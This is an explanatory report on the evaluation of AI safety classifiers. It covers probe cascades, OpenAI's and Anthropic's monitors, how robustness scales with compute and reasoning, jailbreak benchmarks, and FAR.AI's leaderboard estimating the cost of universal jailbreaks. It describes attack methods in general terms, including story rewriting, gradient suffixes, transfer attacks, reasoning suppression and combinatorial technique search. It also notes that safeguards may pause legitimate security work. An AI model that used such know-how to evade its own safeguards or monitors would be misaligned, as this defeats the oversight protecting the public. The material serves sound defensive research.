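The probe in the second row has a 13.6% false-positive rate on long inputs, which would be unacceptable. Anthropic's deployed probe is similar in that it also uses a running average, but it reads every layer and its training penalises this kind of false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues cut their test exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so their comparison of probe designs doesn't show how well Anthropic's probe handles much longer ones.

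Kramár and colleagues found that the obvious solution, training on long inputs, worked. But it made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations for a million tokens don't fit in the chips' memory. The selected probe did nearly as well after training only on short inputs.

The last column is relevant to Anthropic's claim that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can't easily manipulate a model's internal activations. For these attacks, another language model rewrote each harmful request as part of a story. The selected probe beat Gemini 2.5 Flash on jailbreaks that were already public, but missed about twice as many of the rewritten attacks as Gemini did. The rewriting model had one try at each request, but it did not do significantly better in an earlier version of the test that let it revise after a failure. So a probe may handle strange encodings well and still miss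 a harmful request in ordinary, fluent prose. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

They too use a cascade, but with a different rule. The system allows a request when the probe's score is very low, blocks it when the score is very high, and sends it to the language model only when the score is in between. Passing on about 8% of requests gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. Another setting matched or beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Letting the probe block requests by itself saves money, but it also means that nothing rechecks the most confident false alarms, whereas Anthropic's system always rechecks them.

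### OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI's biology safeguard uses two classifiers in sequence, according to the GPT-5 system card, which Cunningham and colleagues quote. The first is fast and decides only whether the content is about biology. The second costs more to run and judges whether that content is dangerous.

Recognising a subject is easier than recognising bad intent. An attacker who wants help with a pathogen has to hide the whole topic from the first classifier, and a harmless cover story about the purpose won't help. However, the first classifier also sends every harmless biology question, including students' homework, to the second stage. The share $e$ in the cost formula above is therefore at least the share of traffic that concerns biology. The second classifier also has to judge intent without help from the first, while in Anthropic's design the probe contributes to the final score.

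The designs have since become more alike. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "activation classifiers", which monitor the model's internal activations as it writes. OpenAI first used them with its GPT-5.6 models. When the activations suggest that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check runs, so a false alarm at the first stage causes a short wait. OpenAI runs these classifiers alongside its layered monitor for biological, chemical and cyber misuse. That monitor reads requests and answers, and sends higher-risk cyber content for deeper review.

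OpenAI also trains Astra itself to refuse dangerous biology requests, and does this separately from training the classifiers so that the two are less likely to share blind spots. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra without the classifiers responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe biology requests, up from 94.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Wrong refusals of harmless biology requests rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. The tests use difficult prompts, so these figures don't describe ordinary traffic and aren't comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%.

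OpenAI runs another system on Astra that checks the model's private reasoning and actions for signs that it is doing something its user never authorised. The company says this comes "with significant compute cost". It also expects its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at first. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the checks may slow, pause or stop defensive security work, and sometimes tasks with no obvious connection to security.

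## Does more computing power make a classifier harder to beat?

Extra computing power can make a classifier harder to beat, but in most experiments so far, the computation needed to attack has grown more slowly than the computation spent on defense. A developer can spend the extra computation on a larger classifier, on more adversarial training, or on letting the classifier reason at length before it decides.

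Let $D$ be the computation the defender spends, and $A$ the computation an attacker needs to reach some fixed success rate. If

$$A \propto D^{s},$$

then each doubling of $D$ multiplies $A$ by $2^s$. When $s$ is 1, the two costs grow at the same rate. When $s$ is 0.5, doubling the defender's spending costs the attacker only 41% more.

How often each side must do extra work also matters. Adversarial training mostly adds computation once, but a larger classifier or longer reasoning adds it to every check. On a service with 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful, the company would do the extra work 10 million times a day, while attackers would do theirs 100 times. A cascade narrows this gap by running the more intensive check only on suspicious exchanges.

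### Larger models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, turned language models of many sizes into classifiers and attacked them. The Pythia classifiers had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters, and those from Alibaba's newer Qwen2.5 family had up to 14 billion. The tasks included spotting spam and telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Each attack added a short string of tokens to a text without changing the correct label. The simplest attack tried random strings. The strongest, a gradient-based attack, used white-box access to calculate which changes would most help fool the classifier.

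Larger classifiers were not reliably harder to beat. On film reviews, the gradient-based attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia classifier and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a classifier with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference. Accuracy on unaltered text was a poor guide to how well a classifier resisted attack, since even the smallest spam classifier was at least 98% accurate.

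Random differences in training explain some of the inconsistency. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), an early account of the same project, reports that these differences could affect robustness more than doubling a model's size did, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase did. The researchers suspect that training can produce many models that handle ordinary text equally well, but that only some of them also withstand attacks.

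A larger model does cost more to attack, because most attacks have to run it. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured this cost for open chat models. They allowed up to ten steps per harmful request and counted the computation used by the target, the attacker and an automatic judge. Their main measure is the average computation per request at which an attack has succeeded on half the requests:

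$$C_{50}=\min_{\lambda}\{\bar C(\lambda) : R(\lambda)\ge 0.5\}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of steps allowed, $R(\lambda)$ is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within those steps, and $\bar C(\lambda)$ is the average computation used. The table gives $C_{50}$ in trillions of arithmetic operations for two sizes of Qwen2.5, measured on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set.

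| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | Increase in cost | Success within ten steps (small model, large model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | 24.3 | 482.0 | 19.8 times | 98%, 67% |
| Rewriting by another language model | 18.2 | 48.3 | 2.7 times | 99%, 94% |
| Ready-made templates | 8.5 | 23.2 | 2.7 times | 100%, 93% |

The larger model has 14 times as many parameters and takes roughly 14 times as much compute to run. In the formula above, $s$ is about 1.1 for the gradient-based attack and 0.4 for the other two. An attacker can choose the method that takes the least compute, so the lower figure matters more. A second test set, which shares some requests with JailbreakBench, gave nearly the same results.

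The 19.8-fold increase also overstates how much harder the larger model was to fool. Each step of the gradient-based attack runs the target more than 100 times, so most of the increase comes from the extra computation needed to run a bigger model. A template attack runs the target once per attempt, and the judge, which stayed the same size, accounts for most of its measured computation.

An attacker can use even less computing power by preparing the gradient-based attack on a small open model and sending the result to a larger one. Ehghaghi and colleagues tried this with the smallest Qwen2.5 model against the newer Qwen3-8B and succeeded on 6% of requests in one test set and 15% in the other. This was much weaker than a direct attack, and running more steps on the small model soon stopped helping.

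### More adversarial training

Adversarial training made a much clearer difference than size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current classifier, added 200 of the attacked texts to a pool, and trained the classifier on a mix of attacked and ordinary texts. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%, and with more rounds it fell below 5%.

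The extra training took little computation compared with building the original models. On spam, extra training that used 0.001% of a Pythia model's original training computation cut the success rate of one attack from 50% to under 10%. For each message, that attack used about a tenth as much computation as all of the extra training.

But attackers could catch up by adding less computation than the defender did. Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needed to reach a 2% success rate on spam as adversarial training continued, and the slope $s$ was below 1 for every model size. Larger models started from a better position. If that trend continues, a large enough model could eventually take more computation to attack than to defend, but no model in the study had reached that point.

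The researchers attacked each message separately, so these slopes compare computing power that the defender uses once with computing power that the attacker uses for every message. An attacker who needs to get thousands of different messages through might therefore still use more than the defender. A universal jailbreak removes this disadvantage, because the attacker can search for it once and reuse it.

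Larger classifiers needed fewer attack examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness. This trade is worthwhile when people write the attacks by hand and their time is the main expense. The finding also fits the Redwood team's suspicion that its 304-million-parameter classifier was too small to learn much from a few thousand handwritten attacks.

Larger models also retained more of the benefit of this training when the attack changed slightly. Howe and colleagues trained classifiers on attacks that added a string at the end of a text, then tested them with the string in other positions. When it was near the end, the larger models kept most of their protection and the smaller ones lost more. When it was at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. The researchers got less consistent results when they trained on random strings and tested with the gradient-based attack.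 In the early account only the larger models benefited, while in the later paper the smaller models benefited more.

More training can even make a model easier to attack with methods the training didn't cover. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version given further safety training on attacks in ordinary language. The extra training raised the effort required for the language-model rewriting attack by more than half, but the gradient-based attack's success rate within ten steps rose from 28% to 63%. In another family of models, Tulu 3, ready-made templates succeeded on 51% of requests after an early stage of training and on 88% after two later stages, which trained the model on people's preferences and on tasks with checkable answers.

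### Where adversarial training levels off

Results from image classifiers can be used to forecast what would happen if developers kept scaling up adversarial training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as cats and ships. The attacker could change each pixel's value by at most about 3% of its full range. Classifiers were almost perfect on unaltered pictures, but the best one before this work classified only 71% of attacked pictures correctly.

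The researchers trained classifiers of many sizes on different amounts of computer-generated data and fitted a formula to their average errors:

$$L = \frac{a}{P^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{M^{\beta}} + E.$$

$P$ is the number of parameters, $M$ is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. Adding parameters and pictures shrinks the first two terms, but no amount of either reduces $E$. The full version also includes the quality of the generated pictures, because poor pictures raise $E$.

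Bartoldson and colleagues used these results to decide how to divide their computation, and raised the record to 74%. Their best classifier trained on 300 million pictures and used more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack will climb slowly and level off near 90%. Matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as their best classifier used. Running that many would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

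Part of this ceiling comes from the test. People shown the altered pictures that had fooled the best classifier often disagreed with the official labels too. The researchers estimated that about 10% of attacked pictures no longer showed what their labels claimed, so people would also score only about 90%. The text equivalent is a harmful request reworded until it is no longer harmful. A classifier should let that request through, and a test that counts this as a failure makes perfect robustness look impossible.

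Later work suggests that a shortage of computing power does not fully explain the remaining gap. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied all the images that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. By one measure, real photographs of a class vary in only about 10 independent directions, but the images that an ordinary network confidently assigned to the class varied in about 3,060. Many of these images look like random noise to people.

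If the "cat" images fill almost all of the space, then almost any picture is close to one of them, and an attacker has to change very little. To illustrate this, the researchers replaced the set of cat images with a simple ellipsoid. The average squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid's surface is about

$$\frac{3072-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\sqrt{d/6}-R\Big\}^2,$$

where $d$ is the number of directions and $R$ is the ellipsoid's typical radius. With only a few directions, the result is about 500, nearly the same as the average between two random pictures. With all 3,072, it falls to about 50 for an ellipsoid roughly as large as the network's real set.

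Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 networks and found that those with fewer directions were more robust. Even the most robust networks were far from the figure for real photographs. A correlation across 18 networks doesn't prove that the extra directions cause the weakness, and text has no direct equivalent of these distances. But if the explanation is right, more computation will help only to the extent that it stops a classifier from being confident about inputs that make no sense to people.

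### Longer reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and a developer can let it write more of them. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether writing more steps makes a model harder to attack in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They gave two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, arithmetic problems containing a passage the models were told to ignore. The attacker wrote that passage to try to get a particular wrong answer, such as 42.

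For an attack of a given strength, the success rate usually fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also protected them against malicious instructions hidden in web pages. The researchers had not trained the models on these attacks. This is an advantage over adversarial training, because a developer can't predict every attack.

The models' rules in these tests were clear, but requests for harmful information are more ambiguous. Longer reasoning made little difference on those requests when an automated attacker could keep revising them. The attacker often removed any sign of bad intent until the model's policy might allow the request. Zaremba and colleagues therefore attribute the attacker's success more to a mismatch between the policy and the automatic grader than to a lack of robustness. Longer reasoning did help against a fixed set of 35 published jailbreaks.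 A content classifier for biology often has to judge ambiguous requests, such as a question that could come from a vaccine researcher or an attacker, so the arithmetic results may be a poor guide to how much it would gain from longer reasoning.

Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They worked until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. The researchers then tried those prompts at the other levels.

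| | Least reasoning | Second level | Third level | Fourth level | Most reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of attacks found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The number of attempts roughly doubled between the lowest and highest levels. If the highest level used more than about twice as much computation as the lowest, the defender's computation grew by a larger factor than the attacker's number of attempts.

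Attackers can also try to make a model reason less. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this, and it made o1-mini in particular easier to fool. Developers can at least watch for answers that follow unusually little reasoning.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated parts of the work on 12 open models and found the same split. When the model QwQ-32B used 16,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 100, the share of instructions planted in its input that it ignored rose from 35% to about 75%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need an average of four attempts instead of about 1.5, while the defender used 160 times as much reasoning. Longer reasoning did not make the models noticeably better at refusing harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every length.

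Their main objection is that the earlier study assumed attackers couldn't see the reasoning. If they can, longer reasoning gives the model more chances to write something harmful. As with repeated attempts, the risk accumulates. If each token has an independent one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful token is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. When Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning instead of the final answer, one model's resistance to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. A classifier can keep its reasoning private, but a company that shows users the protected model's reasoning needs to check that reasoning too.

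Reasoning also depends on how well the model interprets its input. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested image-reading models that had received different amounts of adversarial training. They told the models to ignore any text in a picture, then altered the picture to make the models repeat that text. The instruction made the attack much harder against the model with the most adversarial training. It made no clear difference for a model with less, and didn't protect a model with none.

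A reasoning model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b followed the same pattern. It gained little from longer reasoning until the researchers trained its image-reading component to withstand attacks. When shown an altered photograph of a weevil, the improved version mentioned the insect's distinctive snout 28 times in its reasoning, while the original concluded there was no snout and gave the wrong answer. If text works the same way, a classifier that can't interpret a disguised request will gain little from longer reasoning.

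### Classifiers that reason

OpenAI already uses reasoning models as classifiers. Its internal Safety Reasoner and the open gpt-oss-safeguard models read a written policy and the content, reason about how the policy applies, and give a decision. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computation in some recent launches. Anthropic estimates about 1% for its newest probe-based system, though the two systems cover different products and kinds of harm.

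The 16% is an upper figure. OpenAI limits the computing power it spends on safety reasoning by using small classifiers to choose what the Safety Reasoner reads. It sometimes runs the reasoning in the background so that users don't wait. OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and a lot of safety reasoning, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks.

Training for the task has improved these classifiers much more than size has. In a test from OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), a model had to apply several policies to the same text and get every one right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, and one about a sixth of its size scored 43.6%. The general-purpose models from which OpenAI made them scored 32.5% and 32.1%. On a public collection of toxic chatbot requests, the smaller safeguard model did slightly better than the larger one. OpenAI also found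 that ordinary classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

None of these scores measures resistance to attack. OpenAI did test gpt-oss-safeguard against jailbreaks, but as a chatbot, which isn't its intended use. One of the chat tests, which may still be relevant, measured how often a model kept to its instructions when a user's message tried to override them. The smaller safeguard model did so 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the model it came from. A reasoning classifier has to read text written by an attacker without obeying it, so the same weakness could affect its decisions.

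### Capability and resistance

More capable models tend to be only slightly harder to jailbreak, which suggests that computing power alone does not make models robust. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute compared models' resistance in a public attack competition with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$).

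The talk is from December 2025, so it doesn't cover the newest models. The institute's own attackers found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested by the end of 2025, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Some systems had nevertheless become much harder to break. Davies compared two models released six months apart. The institute's team broke the older one in about 10 minutes but needed more than seven hours to break the newer one. Davies attributes improvements like this mainly to targeted work, such as separate classifiers and training against attacks, rather than to the models becoming more capable. The 40-fold difference probably overstates the progress, because the team broke the older model with a public attack it already knew.

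## How is resistance to attack measured?

Davies's team measures a system's resistance by how long experts need to break it. Other testers report the share of attacks that succeed, the money an attacker would spend, or the number of vulnerabilities found per query. Nobody can convert one measure into another without knowing who attacked, what tools they had and when they gave up. The table compares the five main kinds of test.

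| Kind of test | Usual measure | Does the attack adapt to the target? | What it means to find no jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | Share of prompts that get a harmful answer | No | The system resists these prompts |
| Automated attack | Success rate or cost within a budget | Usually | This program fails within this budget |
| Paid expert red-teaming | Hours of work, or vulnerabilities per query | Yes | These experts found nothing in the time they had |
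| Public bounty | Whether anyone earns the reward | Yes | Nobody who joined found a jailbreak and reported it |
| Government testing | Hours of expert work | Yes | The government's team found nothing with its access and time |

The rule of three works for time as well as for test cases. If attackers find jailbreaks at a steady average rate and $T$ hours pass without one, the average time per discovery is above about $T/3$, with 95% confidence. Red-teamers spent 1,736 hours on Anthropic's newest system without finding a universal jailbreak, which would put that average above about 580 hours if the rate were steady. But a new idea or a better tool can suddenly raise the rate, as when outside experts with automated tools broke the two-stage cascade.

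### Fixed benchmarks

A fixed benchmark sends every system the same prompts, so it is cheap to repeat and easy to use for comparisons, but it doesn't change a prompt after the model refuses it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, distinguishes red-teaming from benchmarks because human experts go back and forth with the model.

Models with high benchmark scores can still be attacked successfully. In November 2025, GPT-5 averaged 0.98 out of 1 on HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025). A month later, Davies, whose team had worked with OpenAI on GPT-5, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the team had found jailbreaks in every frontier system it tested. The HELM average also hides large differences between models. Grok-4 averaged 0.84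 despite scoring only 0.40 on HarmBench, because the average includes easier tests and one that measures social bias.

Newer benchmarks fix some of these problems. Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming contests, uses attacks from those contests in its benchmarks and keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that one jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of success after about 50 attempts on Astra and 12 on Neon. They aren't independent, given the power law described earlier, so most requests would probably take more attempts.

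A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a benchmark with only harmful prompts. The FORTRESS leaderboard from Scale Labs therefore publishes two scores, one for harmful answers and one for refusals of harmless requests, but ranks models only by the first. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines both kinds of error. The index uses four public evaluations and a new one that tests whether models still refuse under common attack techniques.

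MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, measures how much an attack changes a system's behaviour. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, took prompts from an existing safety benchmark, ran them both plain and with publicly known jailbreaks, and had the same automatic graders judge all the answers. They define

$$\text{resilience gap} = \text{safe rate without attack} - \text{safe rate under attack}.$$

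Since only the attack changes, the gap separates weakness under attack from a general willingness to give harmful answers. Goel and colleagues suggest that companies set a maximum gap for each kind of harm before releasing a product. But the gap is misleading on its own. A system whose safe rate falls from 60% to 55% has a smaller gap than one that falls from 99% to 90%, but the second is much safer under attack. The second system's nine-point gap also obscures a tenfold increase in harmful answers, from 1% to 10%.

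The 2025 version was a draft to test the method. It covered only open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and didn't name them. The underlying benchmark uses single requests in English, so it can't measure attacks spread over a conversation.

### Searching for a jailbreak

Expert testers can change their approach whenever an attack fails, so the time they need to break a system is a more realistic measure of resistance. That time also depends heavily on the testers. The same Grok or Claude model might take one team an afternoon and another a month, and teams that have broken many similar systems have an advantage. Comparisons are most useful when one team tests several systems with similar methods. Davies's team, which does this, found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

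Automated attacks depend less on the tester's skill, and their cost is easier to measure. The UK AI Security Institute reported in February 2026 that an automated attack had beaten two leading classifiers for a few hundred dollars, but had triggered a very large number of flags. Whether such an attack is practical depends on what the company does with the flags. The attacker needs a supply of new accounts if the company suspends accounts after repeated blocks, but the flags barely hinder the attacker if the company judges every exchange separately.

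Adam Gleave, who heads the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, said in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that account bans are weak because attackers can buy new accounts cheaply from resellers. He suggested requiring a minimum deposit, which would make each ban more expensive for the attacker without requiring proof of identity. A full measure of the burden on attackers would include these expenses, their time and the risk of getting caught.

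### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which compares four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each. The researchers tested the companies' ordinary commercial services, so the results reflect both the models' own training and any classifiers around them.

The researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and adapted them so that the companies wouldn't recognise the exact wording. Of these, 23 are ways of framing a harmful request, 21 add supporting material, 17 change the request's form, and 6 are scripted follow-up messages. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

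The attacks had 360 goals, evenly divided among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half were technical requests for information with little legitimate use, and outside experts reviewed these requests. The other half openly stated a harmful purpose.

Running every combination on every goal would have taken 540,000 attempts per model. The researchers instead used a funnel with three stages:

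1. Each combination faced eight goals in each domain and advanced in that domain if it succeeded on at least four.
2. The survivors faced 24 new goals and had to succeed on at least half.
3. The remaining combinations faced all 72 goals in the domain. Those that succeeded on at least 75% counted as universal jailbreaks.

The first stage takes 60,000 attempts per model, a ninth of the full number, and misses few effective jailbreaks. A jailbreak that works on 75% of goals has about a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four out of eight.

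| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |

Each jailbreak in the table worked in at least one of the five domains. Two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had none. Newer models weren't always stronger. The expert's combinations had produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3, and Grok 4.5 had none. But in each of the other domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3.

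### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing the cost of the random search by the number of jailbreaks it found. They imply total spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. The search found no jailbreaks for the other two models, so the researchers calculated a lower bound on the average cost instead.

Suppose a tester tries $n$ random combinations at an average cost of $c$ each, and none works. By the rule of three, the true share $p$ of working combinations is below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. An attacker who keeps drawing at random spends an average of $c/p$ to find one, so

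$$\text{average cost} = \frac{c}{p} > \frac{cn}{3}.$$

If a tester tries 1,000 combinations and none works, fewer than about 0.3% can be working jailbreaks, and an attacker would need more than 333 tries on average. The whole search costs $cn$, so if it cost $30,000 and found nothing, the lower bound on the attacker's average cost would be $10,000. A tester who tried twice as many combinations and still found nothing would double that bound, even though the model hadn't changed.

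Timm and colleagues' full formula also accounts for the early screening and for near-duplicate combinations. It gives the same bound, $14,200, for every model and domain where the search found nothing, even though testing cost more on some models than on others. The bound therefore can't be used to tell whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The bound is also on the average cost, so a lucky attacker may pay much less. If the true average were $14,200, an attacker who spent a third of that would succeed about 28% of the time.

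The finite costs also depend on how they are calculated. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts a cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5 at $24, again dividing spending by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who stops at the first jailbreak but wants to be sure it is reliable. This attacker tests each promising combination on 103 requests, which gives an 80% chance of confirming a jailbreak that works 85% of the time while rarely accepting one that works only 75% of the time. The cost rises to $206, or to $954 if the attacker skips the cheap early screening. Grok remained the cheapest model to break under every set of assumptions, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any of the prices.

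All these estimates are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They include the price of using the models but not the work of collecting and adapting the techniques.

### Why the expert found more

Random search found a universal jailbreak in 6.3% of combinations against Grok and 1.8% against Gemini. Without feedback from the models during the test, an expert produced combinations that worked 77% of the time against Grok and 46% against Gemini, which is 12 and 26 times the random-search rates.

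The expert mostly used a small set of techniques that had worked before and left out those that did little or made attacks worse. Random search includes the weak techniques as often as the good ones. If an attack needs five particular techniques and random search includes each one half the time, only one combination in 32 will have all five. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that almost no technique works alone, so choosing combinations well matters a lot. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains.

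However, the expert's success rates across the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model followed almost the same order as those of the random search, with a rank correlation of 0.93, and the expert found no new kinds of weakness. A low-effort random search may therefore be enough to show where a system is weak, even though it badly underestimates how weak the system is.

### The part the classifiers played

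The researchers also sent each request ten times without a jailbreak and recorded how often the service blocked it before the model began to answer. Such blocks usually come from a separate input filter. The table shows these block rates for the technical requests, alongside the cost estimates for an attacker who stops at the first reliable jailbreak.

| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro: requests blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost | Grok 4.5: requests blocked | Grok 4.5: cost |
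|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 97% | Above $14,200 | 81% | Above $14,200 |
| Chemical | 3% | $307 | 39% | $102 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 0% | $393 | 3% | $136 |
| Explosives | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 |
| Cyber | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 |

Both models resisted universal jailbreaks only in biology, where their services blocked most plain requests. This suggests that the filters made a large difference, and that Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, know how to build filters that withstand these attacks but haven't applied them to the other domains. Gleave attributes this to companies starting with biology, partly because the line between harmful and harmless requests is clearer there than in chemistry.

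Defenses other than a front-end filter can also stop the attacks. Claude Fable 5's service blocked every plain request in all five domains. GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked only about 3% of the technical chemistry requests, yet the model had no universal jailbreak in chemistry, so its training or checks on its answers must have stopped the attacks.

FAR.AI sent no harmless requests, so the leaderboard doesn't measure false positives. A company could reach the top by blocking every question about chemistry. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake ferments, the service treated it as a biology question and switched him to a weaker model.

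### Attacks that FAR.AI left out

Every attack on the leaderboard is static, including the scripted follow-up messages. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running a separate search against each model for so many combinations would have taken too many resources. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust systems, where static attacks stop making progress.

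The exclusion matters most for the two models with perfect results. Some defences that had stopped almost every static attack failed against Nasr and colleagues' adaptive ones. Five days after the leaderboard came out, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's systems. FAR.AI needs only a few hours to break any open-weight model, but a well-funded group could still manage weeks of work.

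FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, published with the leaderboard, requires that no known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks can reliably get usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. A model that meets the standard may still be insecure, but failing it means the model is open to attacks that competitors already stop. The recommended defences include monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activations, and placing independent filters on requests and answers. Gleave warns that several probes may fail together because they all read the same activations.

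FAR.AI has said it will add new models to its leaderboard as companies release them, and later a section for open-weight models. Its July results describe the systems as they were that month. Companies have since released newer models and can change their classifiers at any time, so a leaderboard position soon goes out of date.

### The grader makes mistakes too

Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of answers, so almost every large test uses a model to label each attack a success or a failure. That model is itself a content classifier, with its own threshold, false positives and false negatives.

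Timm and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to give each answer three scores between 0 and 1: how fully it complied, how relevant it was to the attacker's goal, and how much of a list of harmful details it contained. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least 0.75 on the first two and 0.5 on the third. Members of FAR.AI's red team then labelled 600 answers by hand. The automated grading matched their labels 89% of the time. It counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

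The 89% agreement rate depends on the mix of answers in the sample. A grader that called every attack a failure would have agreed with people on 59% of the answers. The final figures are also slightly biased in the grader's favour. The team rechecked the 84 answers where the grader and the first human label disagreed, and sided with the grader on 18. It didn't recheck the answers where both agreed, so any shared mistakes remained. Before the recheck, the grader's miss rate was 28.5%.

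If an attack really succeeds on a share $t$ of requests, and the grader has miss rate $m$ and false-positive rate $f$, the measured success rate is

$$t(1-m) + (1-t)f.$$

This means an attack must actually succeed more than 75% of the time to meet the 75% threshold. With $m = 23.6\%$ and $f = 2.3\%$, an attack that works on 90% of requests would score only about 69% and wouldn't count as universal. To score 75%, it would have to work on about 98%. In cyber, where the grader missed only 11.4% of successes, working on 85% would be enough. In biology, the grader missed a third of successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score 67% on average and usually fail the test.

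The calculation assumes that the grader misses the same share of every attack's successes, which is probably not true. Ten attacks on Grok 4.3 passed in biology, which would be unlikely if the grader missed a third of each attack's successes. It may mostly miss vague or borderline answers, which weak attacks produce more often. Still, the lack of universal jailbreaks in biology may be partly due to a strict grader, so those answers are worth regrading by hand.

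The grader's miss rate for Claude and GPT models is unknown because the hand-labelled sample contained no confirmed jailbreaks of either. The sample included 100 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and 100 from GPT-5.5. Labellers first marked five of the GPT-5.5 answers as jailbroken. The grader had not counted any of the five as jailbreaks, and reviewers agreed with it after a second look. These may have been difficult cases, since OpenAI trains its models to give a safe partial answer where they once refused, and a grader can easily misjudge an answer that sounds cooperative but leaves out the dangerous part.

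False positives cause the opposite problem when real successes are rare. The grader flagged two of the 100 GPT-5.5 answers, and both flags were wrong. A study that reported a 2% attack success rate from this grader might have found no real jailbreaks. False positives have almost no effect on the count of universal jailbreaks, because 54 of them would have to occur in the same set of 72 answers.

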